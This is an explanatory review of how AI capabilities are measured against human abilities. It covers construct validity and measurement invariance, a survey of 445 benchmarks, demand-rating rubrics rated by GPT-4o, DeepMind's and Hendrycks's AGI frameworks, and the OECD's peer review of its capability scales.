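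*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets a simpler but stricter standard. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations alone cannot show this. Suppose larger models both reason better and memorise more. A benchmark that rewards only memory would then rank models in much the same order as a true test of reasoning, even though reasoning would not cause the scores. To meet this standard, researchers would need experiments that change how well a model reasons without changing its memory.

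Specialists also disagree over whether validity should cover the use of scores. Critics argue that what a score means and whether to use it are separate questions. Shepard (2016) defends treating them as one idea, because a test's purpose shapes its design and the evidence it needs. Shepard's view suits panels better, since a mapping good enough to follow AI progress from year to year may be too crude to guide a school curriculum.

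### Five kinds of evidence

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (AERA, APA and NCME, 2014) groups validity evidence by source. It is the main American reference work on the subject, written by three associations for education research, psychology and educational measurement.

| Source of evidence | What testers examine in people | What a panel would need for AI |
|---|---|---|
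| Content | Experts' judgements of the items | The same judgements |
| Response processes | How people say they solved an item, response times, drafts | Experiments that change one part of an item |
| Internal structure | Patterns in answers to different items | Item-by-item answers from many models |
| Relations to other variables | Scores on other tests, later performance | The same models' results on other benchmarks and on real work |
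| Consequences | Effects of using the scores | Records of what schools, employers and governments did with the ratings |

Expert panels mainly supply evidence about content, using item-by-ability matrices and statistics such as the content validity ratio. Panels can also interpret the other four sources of validity evidence, but someone has to collect that evidence from AI systems and their users.

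Evidence about response processes shows, for instance, whether test-takers reason about a mathematics problem or use a method that works only for those items. Researchers can collect this evidence more easily from models than from people, who remember a question, because a model can usually answer it hundreds of times from a fresh start, with one detail changed each time. *Position* notes that researchers can also give models the same training on a task before comparing them. A model's own account of its reasoning is weaker evidence. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) recommends an external audit of how a system reasons, because the system's stated explanation may not be reliable.

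Desai and colleagues examined internal structure by using item-level answers to test whether pairs of benchmarks measure one trait or two. They predicted withheld answers twice, once from a single trait shared by both benchmarks and once from a separate trait for each, and measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate traits improved accuracy by only 0.011 on average for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, no more than for two reasoning benchmarks (0.016). The method can detect a difference, because separate traits added 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other tested whether they refuse too much.

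Relations to other variables can reveal a mistake that experts could easily make when reading the items. In one item from BBQ, a social bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A panel that mapped BBQ by content alone would probably have missed this. The error would matter because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

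How benchmarks are scored can also create misleading correlations between them. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that sharing a score format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Panels should therefore look for agreement between benchmarks with different score formats.

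The most useful check on a mapping is to compare it with what systems do outside tests, because other benchmarks are still only tests. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores were moderately reliable when the researchers varied the items and prompts, but *Position* reports that they did not predict the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. Some researchers now run a similar check on expert ratings, by testing whether an item's rated demands predict a model's success on it.

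A bad consequence counts against a mapping's validity only if it comes from a fault in the measurement. Suppose a firm hires fewer bookkeepers because a rating correctly showed that AI could do the work. That is a matter for social policy and does not make the rating invalid. If the rating was too high because the questions were in the model's training data, the same outcome is evidence of invalidity. *Position* gives the example of three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI, and connects this to the publicity about AI passing the bar exam. The danger is real, but the case does not show that the lawyers relied on exam results. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* proposes collecting better evidence by measuring how much a system improves people's ability to reach their goals, including how well they perform without it afterwards.

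### A review of 445 benchmarks

Most benchmark developers supply little of this evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. The search began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini left 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark measured, how, and with what justification.

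| Practice | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare with other benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Compare with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compare with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Report uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the articles had a widely accepted one (0.782 × 0.522). A panel can hardly judge whether items fit a construct that nobody has defined. The 53.4% figure is also generous, because it includes authors who only suggested that their design captured what users want. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

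The review left out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, including some very influential ones. Two reviewers read a random sample of 46 articles, and their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.524, which on a yes-or-no question means agreeing about 76% of the time. The review's percentages are therefore approximate, but errors of this size would not change its overall findings.

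Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations from their findings, each with a checklist. Developers should define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative items, explain the limits of reused data, prepare for benchmark items leaking into training data, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) had already separated four levels: a broad background concept, a precise version of it, the instrument and the measurements. They argued that AI researchers tend to go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. A panel could avoid this by writing the precise version before it rates any items.

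Proposals from 2026 cover more of the process. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommendations from 52 studies and organised them into a framework that runs from design to publication. It left out tests of AI agents, where practices are still new. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) covers agents, with a three-layer model of how validity problems compound when several automated stages produce a score. Desai and colleagues released their data so that developers can run a new benchmark on some of the same models and see which existing benchmarks it agrees with. This is probably the easiest proposal for a panel to adopt, because it tests a mapping without requiring a new theory.

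*The Benchmark Trap* goes further and calls many benchmarks largely useless because they lack evidence of construct validity. That is too harsh if the aim is only to rank models. *Position* cites studies in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks. Accuracy changed, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. But this stability depends on the models having the same training data, so it gives little support to comparisons between models and people.

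### Four ways a score can mislead

Messick distinguished between irrelevant difficulty, which makes scores too low, and irrelevant easiness, which makes them too high. The bottles in the first section are an example of irrelevant difficulty. Shortcuts and leaked questions produce irrelevant easiness.

One possible shortcut is to pick the answer with familiar wording. *Position* cites evidence that language models do better when the correct answer is a common string of text. Researchers can check a multiple-choice benchmark for shortcuts by showing a model only the answer options. If the model still does much better than chance, its ordinary score partly reflects clues in the options.

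Training on test items has a similar effect. GSM8K is a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues report that models scored significantly lower on new problems of the same kind, and they recommend keeping some test items secret for later checks. Even if no items leak, developers who repeatedly improve their models against one benchmark can end up with methods that suit its questions better than the wider ability it is meant to measure.

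The wording of a prompt can raise or lower a model's score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift results sharply. Models may also have to follow formatting rules, and 21.1% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review required a structured format for at least some answers. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large study that gave models worked examples before each question. The average rank correlation was 0.25 on four benchmarks that required free answers to match a label exactly, compared with 0.74 on ten others. They suspected that formatting explained the difference, but only three models were in both studies, so swapping two models in a ranking could change a correlation greatly.

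Weak human baselines can distort the comparison. If ten people take a test and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 11 points in each direction. A model that scores eight points above their average may not be better than the group they represent. The choice of test-takers also matters, since a model could outperform paid online workers and still do worse than the professionals whose jobs a panel wants to assess.

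### Equal scores, different abilities

Even a large and well-chosen human baseline is informative only if the test works the same way for people and machines. Psychometricians call this property measurement invariance. *Position* gives the standard definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y).

Here X is the score, ξ is the ability, y is a particular level of that ability, g is the test-taker's group, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that test-takers with the same ability have the same chances of each score, whichever group they are in. A machine and a human with the same ability should therefore have the same expected score.

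A simple model shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let

X = α + λ × ξ + ε,

where α is the average score at zero ability, λ is the number of points that each unit of ability adds, and ε is random error. In an invented test, α is 10 and λ is 8 for people. For AI models, α is 50 because they have memorised some answers, and λ is 4. A person with an ability of 8 and a model with an ability of 6 both score 74 on average. A gain of four points also means different things, since it reflects half a unit of ability in a person and a whole unit in a model.

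Nobody can observe ξ directly, so researchers estimate α and λ for each group from its pattern of answers and test whether the estimates differ between groups. This requires a sample of models, and it is unclear what population the sample should represent. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals.

Invariance can also fail between two AI models. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so in a simple average over questions, an improvement in law counts almost six times as much as an equal improvement in chemistry. A developer could raise a model's average score by training it on law, but few people would call that an increase in general intelligence.

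Personality questionnaires provide some of the clearest failures. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that psychologists examine invariance thoroughly when they move a test from one human group to another, but that invariance remains an open question for language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study by Dorner and colleagues in which three models took a Big Five questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not show the five-factor structure found in people. A common index of internal consistency could still look acceptable, so a routine reliability check would have missed the problem.

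Average scores can hide a model's tendency to give the same answer whatever the question. Suppose a personality questionnaire uses a scale from 1 to 5 and reverses the scoring of half its items. A model that always answers 4 scores 4 on half the items and 2 on the others, for an average of 3. In one human sample, the averages for the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model would seem to have an ordinary personality. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) compared 56 models with large human samples on questionnaires and behavioural tasks, and concluded that the models' apparent profiles came mostly from the instruments.

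Ability tests have correct answers, so agreeing with everything does not help, and these failures do not carry over directly. However, Säuberli and colleagues found only a partial match between the items that are hard for models and those that are hard for people. Items that separate stronger from weaker human readers may therefore be less good at separating stronger from weaker models.

### What factor analyses of models have found

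With enough models, researchers can treat each one as a test-taker and look for factors that explain the scores, as psychologists did with people. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Later studies mostly found a single factor. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found one significant factor in results on eight Danish-language tests, and close to one in comparable Scandinavian and English collections. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 156 models and 10 popular benchmarks, and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance, with every benchmark loading above 0.76 on it.

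The study of 156 models treats 100 as the minimum sample for a valid factor analysis, so the three factors from 29 models are much less secure. But a single factor is not necessarily a machine equivalent of general intelligence. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns argues that such factors often stand in for model size. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 with size and have nothing else in common, they correlate with each other at

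0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

If the observed correlation is 0.85, the partial correlation, which removes the effect of size, is only (0.85 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.21. A panel that saw only the observed correlation could easily conclude that both benchmarks measure the same ability.

Removing the effect of size entirely can overcorrect, because larger models may really be more capable. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores with some measurement error. After accounting for complexity, it fitted results from a public leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on withheld tasks more accurately than observational scaling laws, which condense benchmark scores into a few capability estimates and use those to predict performance on other tasks.

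Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden explain in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that a factor describes differences between individuals and need not correspond to a process inside any one of them. This limit applies to models as well as people, so a general factor across 156 models does not show that each model contains a general reasoning mechanism. Some studies use principal components, which are weighted sums of the scores. Borsboom (2006) objects to treating these as causes of the scores, because the scores determine the components. A panel can therefore use factor analysis to learn that two benchmarks are hard to tell apart, but not to decide what to call the thing they share.

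### Can a machine have a human ability?

*Position* argues that AI researchers should stop using human tests to attribute human traits to machines. It compares the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead. One reason it gives is that test designers calibrate their items on people. The other is that constructs such as personality summarise regularities in human behaviour, which depend on having a body and a social life. Recalibrating a test would not help if the construct had no counterpart in a machine.

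An older objection is that developers can build a system to pass a particular test. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes a program that answered IQ questions by switching between routines, each for a specific kind of question its developers had already seen. It also notes that even among people, small children and people with disabilities need different versions of IQ tests.

Theorists of human testing offer some support for applying human constructs to machines. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as an attribute "of people", but their theory allows a wider use. Physicists apply the concept of temperature to both the sun and the air in a room, although they measure the two in completely different ways, because temperature has the same role in one well-supported theory. By the same logic, a model could have numeracy if its performance followed enough of the laws that numeracy follows in people.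 Messick likewise accepted that scores can describe objects and institutions as well as people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* argues for adapting human tests on practical grounds, since they can isolate basic abilities that popular benchmarks blend together.

The two sides are closer than the title of *Position* suggests. The paper accepts that some traits of machines may overlap with human ones, and it asks for evidence that the relations known from people also hold for machines. The validity of a mapping can therefore differ between constructs. In the case of numeracy, people who can work out a percentage can usually do so again when the names and numbers change, and people who solve hard problems rarely fail easy ones. Researchers can test a model for both patterns. Borsboom and colleagues' standard would also require evidence that something in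 the model plays the causal role that numeracy plays in people.

Many users of a mapping need only a claim about capability. An employer who wants software to check invoices, for example, can test it on invoices. The human construct matters when a panel uses a score to draw conclusions about untested tasks, as in exposure measures based on abilities.

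## Can language models or direct testing replace the panel?

Two newer approaches are meant to avoid the cost and errors of panel ratings. In one, a language model rates what each question demands. In the other, researchers choose tests for each ability, give them to both people and machines, and compare the results. Experts make fewer judgements under both approaches, but they still make the most important ones.

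### Eighteen rubrics

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the demands of 16,108 questions. Their team included Hernández-Orallo and Kyllonen, who had argued for different lists of abilities in the OECD's 2021 volume. The team started from Hernández-Orallo's list, kept seven abilities that apply to text, and split some of them to get 11. They then added five areas of knowledge, such as natural sciences and everyday knowledge.

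The last two of the 18 demands make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or online, where a model could have memorised it. Volume reflects how long a fully competent person would need to read and answer the question.

Each demand has a rubric that describes six levels, from 0 to 5+, with three example tasks per level. GPT-4o receives one rubric and one question at a time, reasons step by step and assigns the question a level. Each question also has a separate score for how hard the answer is to guess. For a question with four options, the score is 75%, because a random guess fails three times out of four.

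The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, and required 289,944 ratings. The people who checked GPT-4o's work usually needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on a single rubric. At that speed, one person would need about 2,900 to 5,800 hours to complete all the ratings.

### A shopping problem on three rubrics

The rubrics include a shopping problem as an example. Sarah buys three oranges at $0.50 each, two apples at $0.75 each and a loaf of bread for $2.25. How much does the fruit cost? The answer is $3.00. The first rating in the table comes from the rubrics, and the other two are plausible ratings based on the published descriptions.

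| Rubric | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | The price of the bread is irrelevant, and the solver has to leave it out |
| Critical thinking | 2 | The solver applies familiar arithmetic in a familiar setting, as when giving change in the fewest coins |
| Knowing what one knows | 1 | It takes little effort to tell whether one can do the sum |

If the problem only gave the numbers of apples and oranges and asked for the number of apples, the first rating would fall to 1. If it gave conflicting prices that the solver had to reconcile, the rating would rise to 3 or more.

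Suppose a benchmark combined ten such problems into one question and gave credit only if all ten answers were right. If errors were independent, a solver who gets each problem right 95% of the time would get the combined question right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The combined question is much harder, but it needs no more arithmetic ability than a single problem. The rubrics would show the added difficulty as a rise in volume.

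### From demands to abilities

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. To estimate a model's ability in logical reasoning, for example, they used its results at each level of demand. At level 3, they counted only questions that required level 3 in logical reasoning and no more than level 3 in anything else. Otherwise, a model could fail because of some other, higher demand.

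They fitted a curve to the share of correct answers at each level of demand. The curve has the same form as the one used in the bookmark method, but question difficulty comes from a rubric instead of people's answers. The model's ability is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Repeating this for all 18 demands gives the model's ability profile.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the benchmark included each of the 699 level 5 questions 500 times, its score would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its share of correct answers at each level would not change. Unlike factor analysis results, the ability estimate also does not depend on which other models the researchers tested.

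The method separates abilities only partly. A question that requires level 4 in both reasoning and knowledge counts towards both estimates, so a model that lacks only the knowledge also gets a lower reasoning estimate.

The profiles suggest that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length did better in logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, and understanding other people's beliefs and intentions, although only about 300 questions tested this last ability. The ratings can also show that a benchmark is mislabelled. For example, one set of civil service exam questions is labelled as a test of logical reasoning but also makes considerable demands on most of the other abilities.

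### Predicting success on new questions

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which new questions a model will answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model using a random forest, a statistical method that averages many decision trees. Each predictor estimated the model's chance of answering a question correctly from the question's ratings on the 18 demands and its guessing number. They compared these predictors with a random forest that used numerical representations of the question's words and with a small Llama model trained to predict success from the full text.

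The table shows the AUROC, which is the probability that a question the model answered correctly gets a higher prediction than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| New questions from | Demand ratings | Trained Llama model | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
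| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Demand ratings have only a small advantage over the trained Llama model, except on unfamiliar benchmarks. In *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a co-author of the research calls the advantage marginal on unfamiliar tasks and puts more emphasis on calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual success rates. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the average error in these probabilities was 3.7 percentage points with demand ratings and 12.1 with the trained Llama model.

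Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary that accompanied the study's publication in *Nature*, reports that the method predicts the performance of models such as GPT-4o with about 88% accuracy, even on unfamiliar tasks. This figure appears to be the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which was 0.88, compared with 0.83 on unfamiliar benchmarks. An AUROC of 0.88 means that the method ranks 88% of pairs of questions correctly, not that it predicts 88% of answers correctly.

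Predictions for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, got much worse on unfamiliar benchmarks, falling from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that too few of the questions were hard for such models. They propose adding harder questions and a second rubric for levels 5 to 10. Newer models are stronger than o1, so the existing questions would probably be even less informative about them.

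These results support the demand ratings more directly than they support the ability profiles, because the random forest did not use the profiles. They also do not show that each rubric measures what it is named for. The researchers found that six of the 19 numbers were enough for comparably good predictions, so a mislabelled rubric might make little difference to accuracy.

### GPT-4o as annotator, grader and test-taker

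To check the ratings, five of the study's authors rated 900 questions, 50 for each rubric, with three people per question. They discussed large disagreements in a Delphi meeting and settled small ones by majority vote. The researchers measured agreement with an index that compares the variance of the ratings with the variance expected if raters chose levels at random:

r = 1 − (observed variance) / (random variance).

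Agreement averaged 0.83 among the human raters before the meeting, and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the group's final ratings. On a six-level scale, the random variance is (6² − 1) / 12 = 2.92. Two raters who always differ by exactly one level have an observed variance of 0.5, so their agreement index is 1 − 0.5 / 2.92 = 0.83. GPT-4o was therefore usually within about one level of the group. Its higher figure does not show that it rates better than the human raters, because it was compared with final ratings in which some individual errors had already been corrected.

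The human raters knew the project well but were not specialists in every subject. Zhou and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to gaps in the raters' knowledge, language difficulties and tiredness. Agreement between GPT-4o and the group was lowest, at 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences such as medicine and law. An independent panel that included doctors and lawyers would be a stronger check.

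GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested. It graded answers together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and screened the questions for wrong answer keys, subjectivity and ambiguity. The screening and grading steps removed 27% of the original 21,996 questions. A computer scientist reviewed 50 questions that GPT-4o had rejected for wrong answer keys, and agreed with it on 32%, disagreed on 6% and was uncertain about 62%. The grading was more dependable, with 98 of 100 manually checked grades found correct.

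Using one model in so many roles could create shared errors. If GPT-4o overlooks a trap in a question, it may rate the question as easy and then answer it incorrectly. Or it may give high ratings to whatever it finds difficult, so that the ratings reflect GPT-4o more than the questions. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, which fits the second case, but it was also the most predictable under the two methods that did not use its ratings, so this is weak evidence of a problem. The ratings also predicted the results of Meta's and DeepSeek's models fairly well.

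Zhou and colleagues respond to doubts about using GPT-4o as the annotator by arguing that no objectively correct levels exist, that human ratings are not a gold standard either, and that the ratings' predictive power is separate evidence for them. This is a reasonable defence of using the ratings for prediction, but it is less convincing for errors that most language models share, because all the test-takers were language models. People could look for such errors by rating the questions that GPT-4o considered easy but most models got wrong.

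Another problem is that the levels do not yet correspond to human performance. As a rule of thumb, the researchers intended about one person in 10^(l−1) to be able to solve a question at level l, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. Yet one of their examples of a possible level 4 question is the Sally-Anne task, which most children can answer by about age five. In this task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. The co-author's post lists better calibration against human populations as future work. Until researchers do this, a model's profile cannot show how it compares with people.

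### Testing people and machines on the same tasks

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind address this comparison in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. The researchers drew on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

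Each faculty includes more specific abilities. Object recognition and visual counting, for example, are separate abilities under perception. With suitable tests for each, researchers could see whether a system that fails PIAAC's bottles question has trouble recognizing the bottles or counting them.

Their protocol has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, remain secret so that they cannot leak into training data, and undergo an independent audit.
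2. Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They should get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people whom the system outperforms, and estimate the uncertainty.

This would provide the human baseline that many benchmarks lack and replace guesses about how a system might perform with actual results. However, the framework is a proposal, and its profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues say good tests are particularly scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they are working with academic researchers to develop some.

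The percentages will need careful interpretation. If 95% of people answer every object recognition question correctly and a system misses one, the system would do worse than 95% of people, but the difference might not matter in practice. On the other hand, a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties would be more of an all-rounder than most people. If the faculties were independent, only about 0.1% of people (0.5¹⁰) would achieve this. They are correlated, so the true share would be higher, but probably still well below half.

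If a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events measures its ability to search instead. Burnell and colleagues would usually test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and give people the same tools, though they accept that researchers will have to decide this for each test. They also say that tests of cognitive abilities cannot replace trials of a system in the job it will do, because the link between test results and performance in the job still needs evidence.

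### A single score for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses ten domains based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model and gives each a weight of 10%, so a system that passes everything scores 100%. Each domain contains narrower abilities with example tasks. One common-sense task is to say whether it takes longer to make a sandwich or bake bread.

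| Domain, out of 10 points | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

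The profile of scores is more informative than the total. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics but none for storing new information in long-term memory, a weakness that a mathematics benchmark would not reveal.

The definition is a list of tasks to test, with no fixed dataset or automatic scoring. Anyone can carry out the tests by hand and add the best benchmarks available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this makes it broader and more robust than a fixed dataset. However, two testers could choose different questions and reach different scores. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including this one, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with human performance. A test's origin in human psychology does not show what well-educated adults would score on the particular questions a tester uses, or whether the test measures the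 same thing in people and machines (measurement invariance).

### Who chooses the domains and weights?

Researchers disagree about which abilities these methods should include. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a tenth of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it but leave it out of their ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections. Zhou and colleagues consider processing speed uninformative about AI, as Kyllonen did in 2021. Kyllonen also suggested leaving out general memory, but three of the ten domains in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI are types of memory.

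Physical abilities are another point of disagreement. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the AGI definition excludes six physical or sensory abilities from a version of CHC with 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded them to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and motors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC but gives sensorimotor ability half the total weight, citing evidence that the body is central to human cognition.

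People who accept the ten domains can still object to weighting them equally. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) points out that a system with 90% in speed and 0% in memory storage would gain nine points for speed, and asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the ordinary average, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a zero in any domain makes the total zero.

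The table applies four rules to GPT-5's published scores. The third assumes a sensorimotor score of zero.

| Rule | GPT-5's total |
|---|---|
| Ten equal weights | 57% |
| 20% for memory storage, the rest shared equally | 51% |
| Half for the ten domains, half for sensorimotor ability | 28.5% |
| Geometric mean of the ten domains | 0% |

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and cover the main areas of cognition. Further testing of GPT-5 could not show whether equal weights are right, because that depends on what the score is for. A company choosing software to answer isolated questions may not care about long-term memory, but one that wants an assistant to learn its procedures over several months would care a great deal.

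A panel is better suited to making such choices than to rating 16,108 questions one by one. It could agree on the domains and weights for a stated purpose before anyone sees the results, write the rubrics, and review a sample of the automated ratings. Assessment specialists could focus on whether the tests isolate the intended abilities, and people who know the work could judge which weaknesses would matter in practice.

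## What does peer review add to a mapping's credibility?

A panel's conclusions depend partly on who its members are, whether it is choosing domains and weights or assigning levels. Peer reviewers can find gaps and contradictions in a mapping, but they also rely on expert judgement, so a different group of reviewers might reach different conclusions.

### What the OECD's reviewers found

In late 2024, 25 researchers in AI, psychology and education reviewed the OECD's capability scales. The OECD divided them into overall reviewers, who judged whether the framework was comprehensive, and domain-specific reviewers, who judged single scales in their own fields. This division makes sense because a computer vision specialist can tell whether the Vision scale fits current research, but only someone who reads all the scales will notice that two of them treat the same problem differently.

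In its methods chapter, the OECD acknowledges limitations found during the review. In later versions, it plans to add capabilities, use benchmarks more consistently, and account for systems made up of several AI agents. It also wants to address overlaps between scales and inconsistent human baselines. The OECD does not attribute these points to particular reviewers in the chapter.

The OECD also reports that feedback led to refinements, but the chapter does not describe them, so readers can see which problems remained after the review but not which ones it solved. If reviewers had persuaded a scale's developers to lower a rating from 3 to 2, for example, readers would want to know how close the decision was.

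At least one contradiction remained after the review. The rule for awarding a level is "most aspects" in one chapter and "all aspects" in another. Reviewers could have found this by comparing the two chapters. Either they missed it, the OECD did not act on their comments, or one of the rules was added after the review.

The OECD published its technical report partly to respond to feedback from computer scientists and policy makers. In its summary of the report, the OECD does not explain why it left the draft Consciousness scale out of the June 2025 release, so it is unclear whether reviewers objected to the scale.

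One possible reason is that the science is unsettled. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the people the OECD thanks for reviews or advice, warns in *AI & Consciousness* (2025) that people may have to decide how to regard AI systems before they have adequate scientific grounds. He thinks mistakes in either direction would be serious, since people could deny rights to conscious beings or sacrifice human interests for machines that have no interests. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, proposed assessing AI systems against the leading neuroscientific theories of consciousness. But the result depends on which theory is right, and a rating of 2 out of 5 would hide that uncertainty.

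The scale may also have seemed irrelevant to the project's purpose. The OECD presents its nine domains as the abilities people use to do their jobs, and an employer can judge a system's work without knowing whether the system is conscious. Whatever the reason, a short explanation would have helped readers. A European Union website's summary of the OECD report presents consciousness as simply one of ten indicators.

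### Who took part, and how independent were they?

The OECD has described the experts behind the scales in several ways:

| OECD text | Description of the experts |
|---|---|
| Blog post | 30 AI researchers, psychologists, labour economists and assessment specialists |
| Chapter on methods | 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts |
| Acknowledgements | 33 people who developed the scales and 33 who gave reviews or advice, introduced as computer scientists and psychologists |

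Only the blog post mentions labour economists. The OECD's acknowledgements list names without disciplines, so some reviewers may have been economists, but probably only a small minority. A lack of economists would matter little for deciding whether a robot can unload a dishwasher, but more for linking the scales to occupations. The OECD made that link in its 2026 exposure measure, published well after the review.

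Assessment specialists took part. The "Lorrie Shephard" on the list of reviewers and advisers is very probably the education researcher Lorrie Shepard, who argues that a test's validity depends on how people use its scores.

None of the 33 developers is listed as a reviewer or adviser. However, the OECD had thanked eight of the 33 reviewers and advisers, along with ten of the developers, for helping with its 2023 volume. Two of the eight, Chandra Bhagavatula and Ernest Davis, had rated AI on PIAAC questions in an OECD study with at least five of the later developers. Another two, Guillaume Avrin and Britta Rüschoff, had contributed to the OECD's 2021 volume.

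The OECD lists reviewers and advisers together, so it is unclear how many of the eight people who had worked on the 2023 volume were reviewers. If the list includes all 25 reviewers, the other eight people on it only gave advice. These could be the same eight who had worked on the 2023 volume, in which case none of the reviewers had. It is also possible that all eight were reviewers, which would be 32% of the 25.

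People who keep accepting invitations to work on a project probably think its basic idea is worthwhile. A researcher who considers human abilities the wrong scale for machines is less likely to agree to review one domain. Reviewers with earlier involvement can still be demanding, and Davis may well have been, since he had been the main sceptic in the 2021 debate over human tests.

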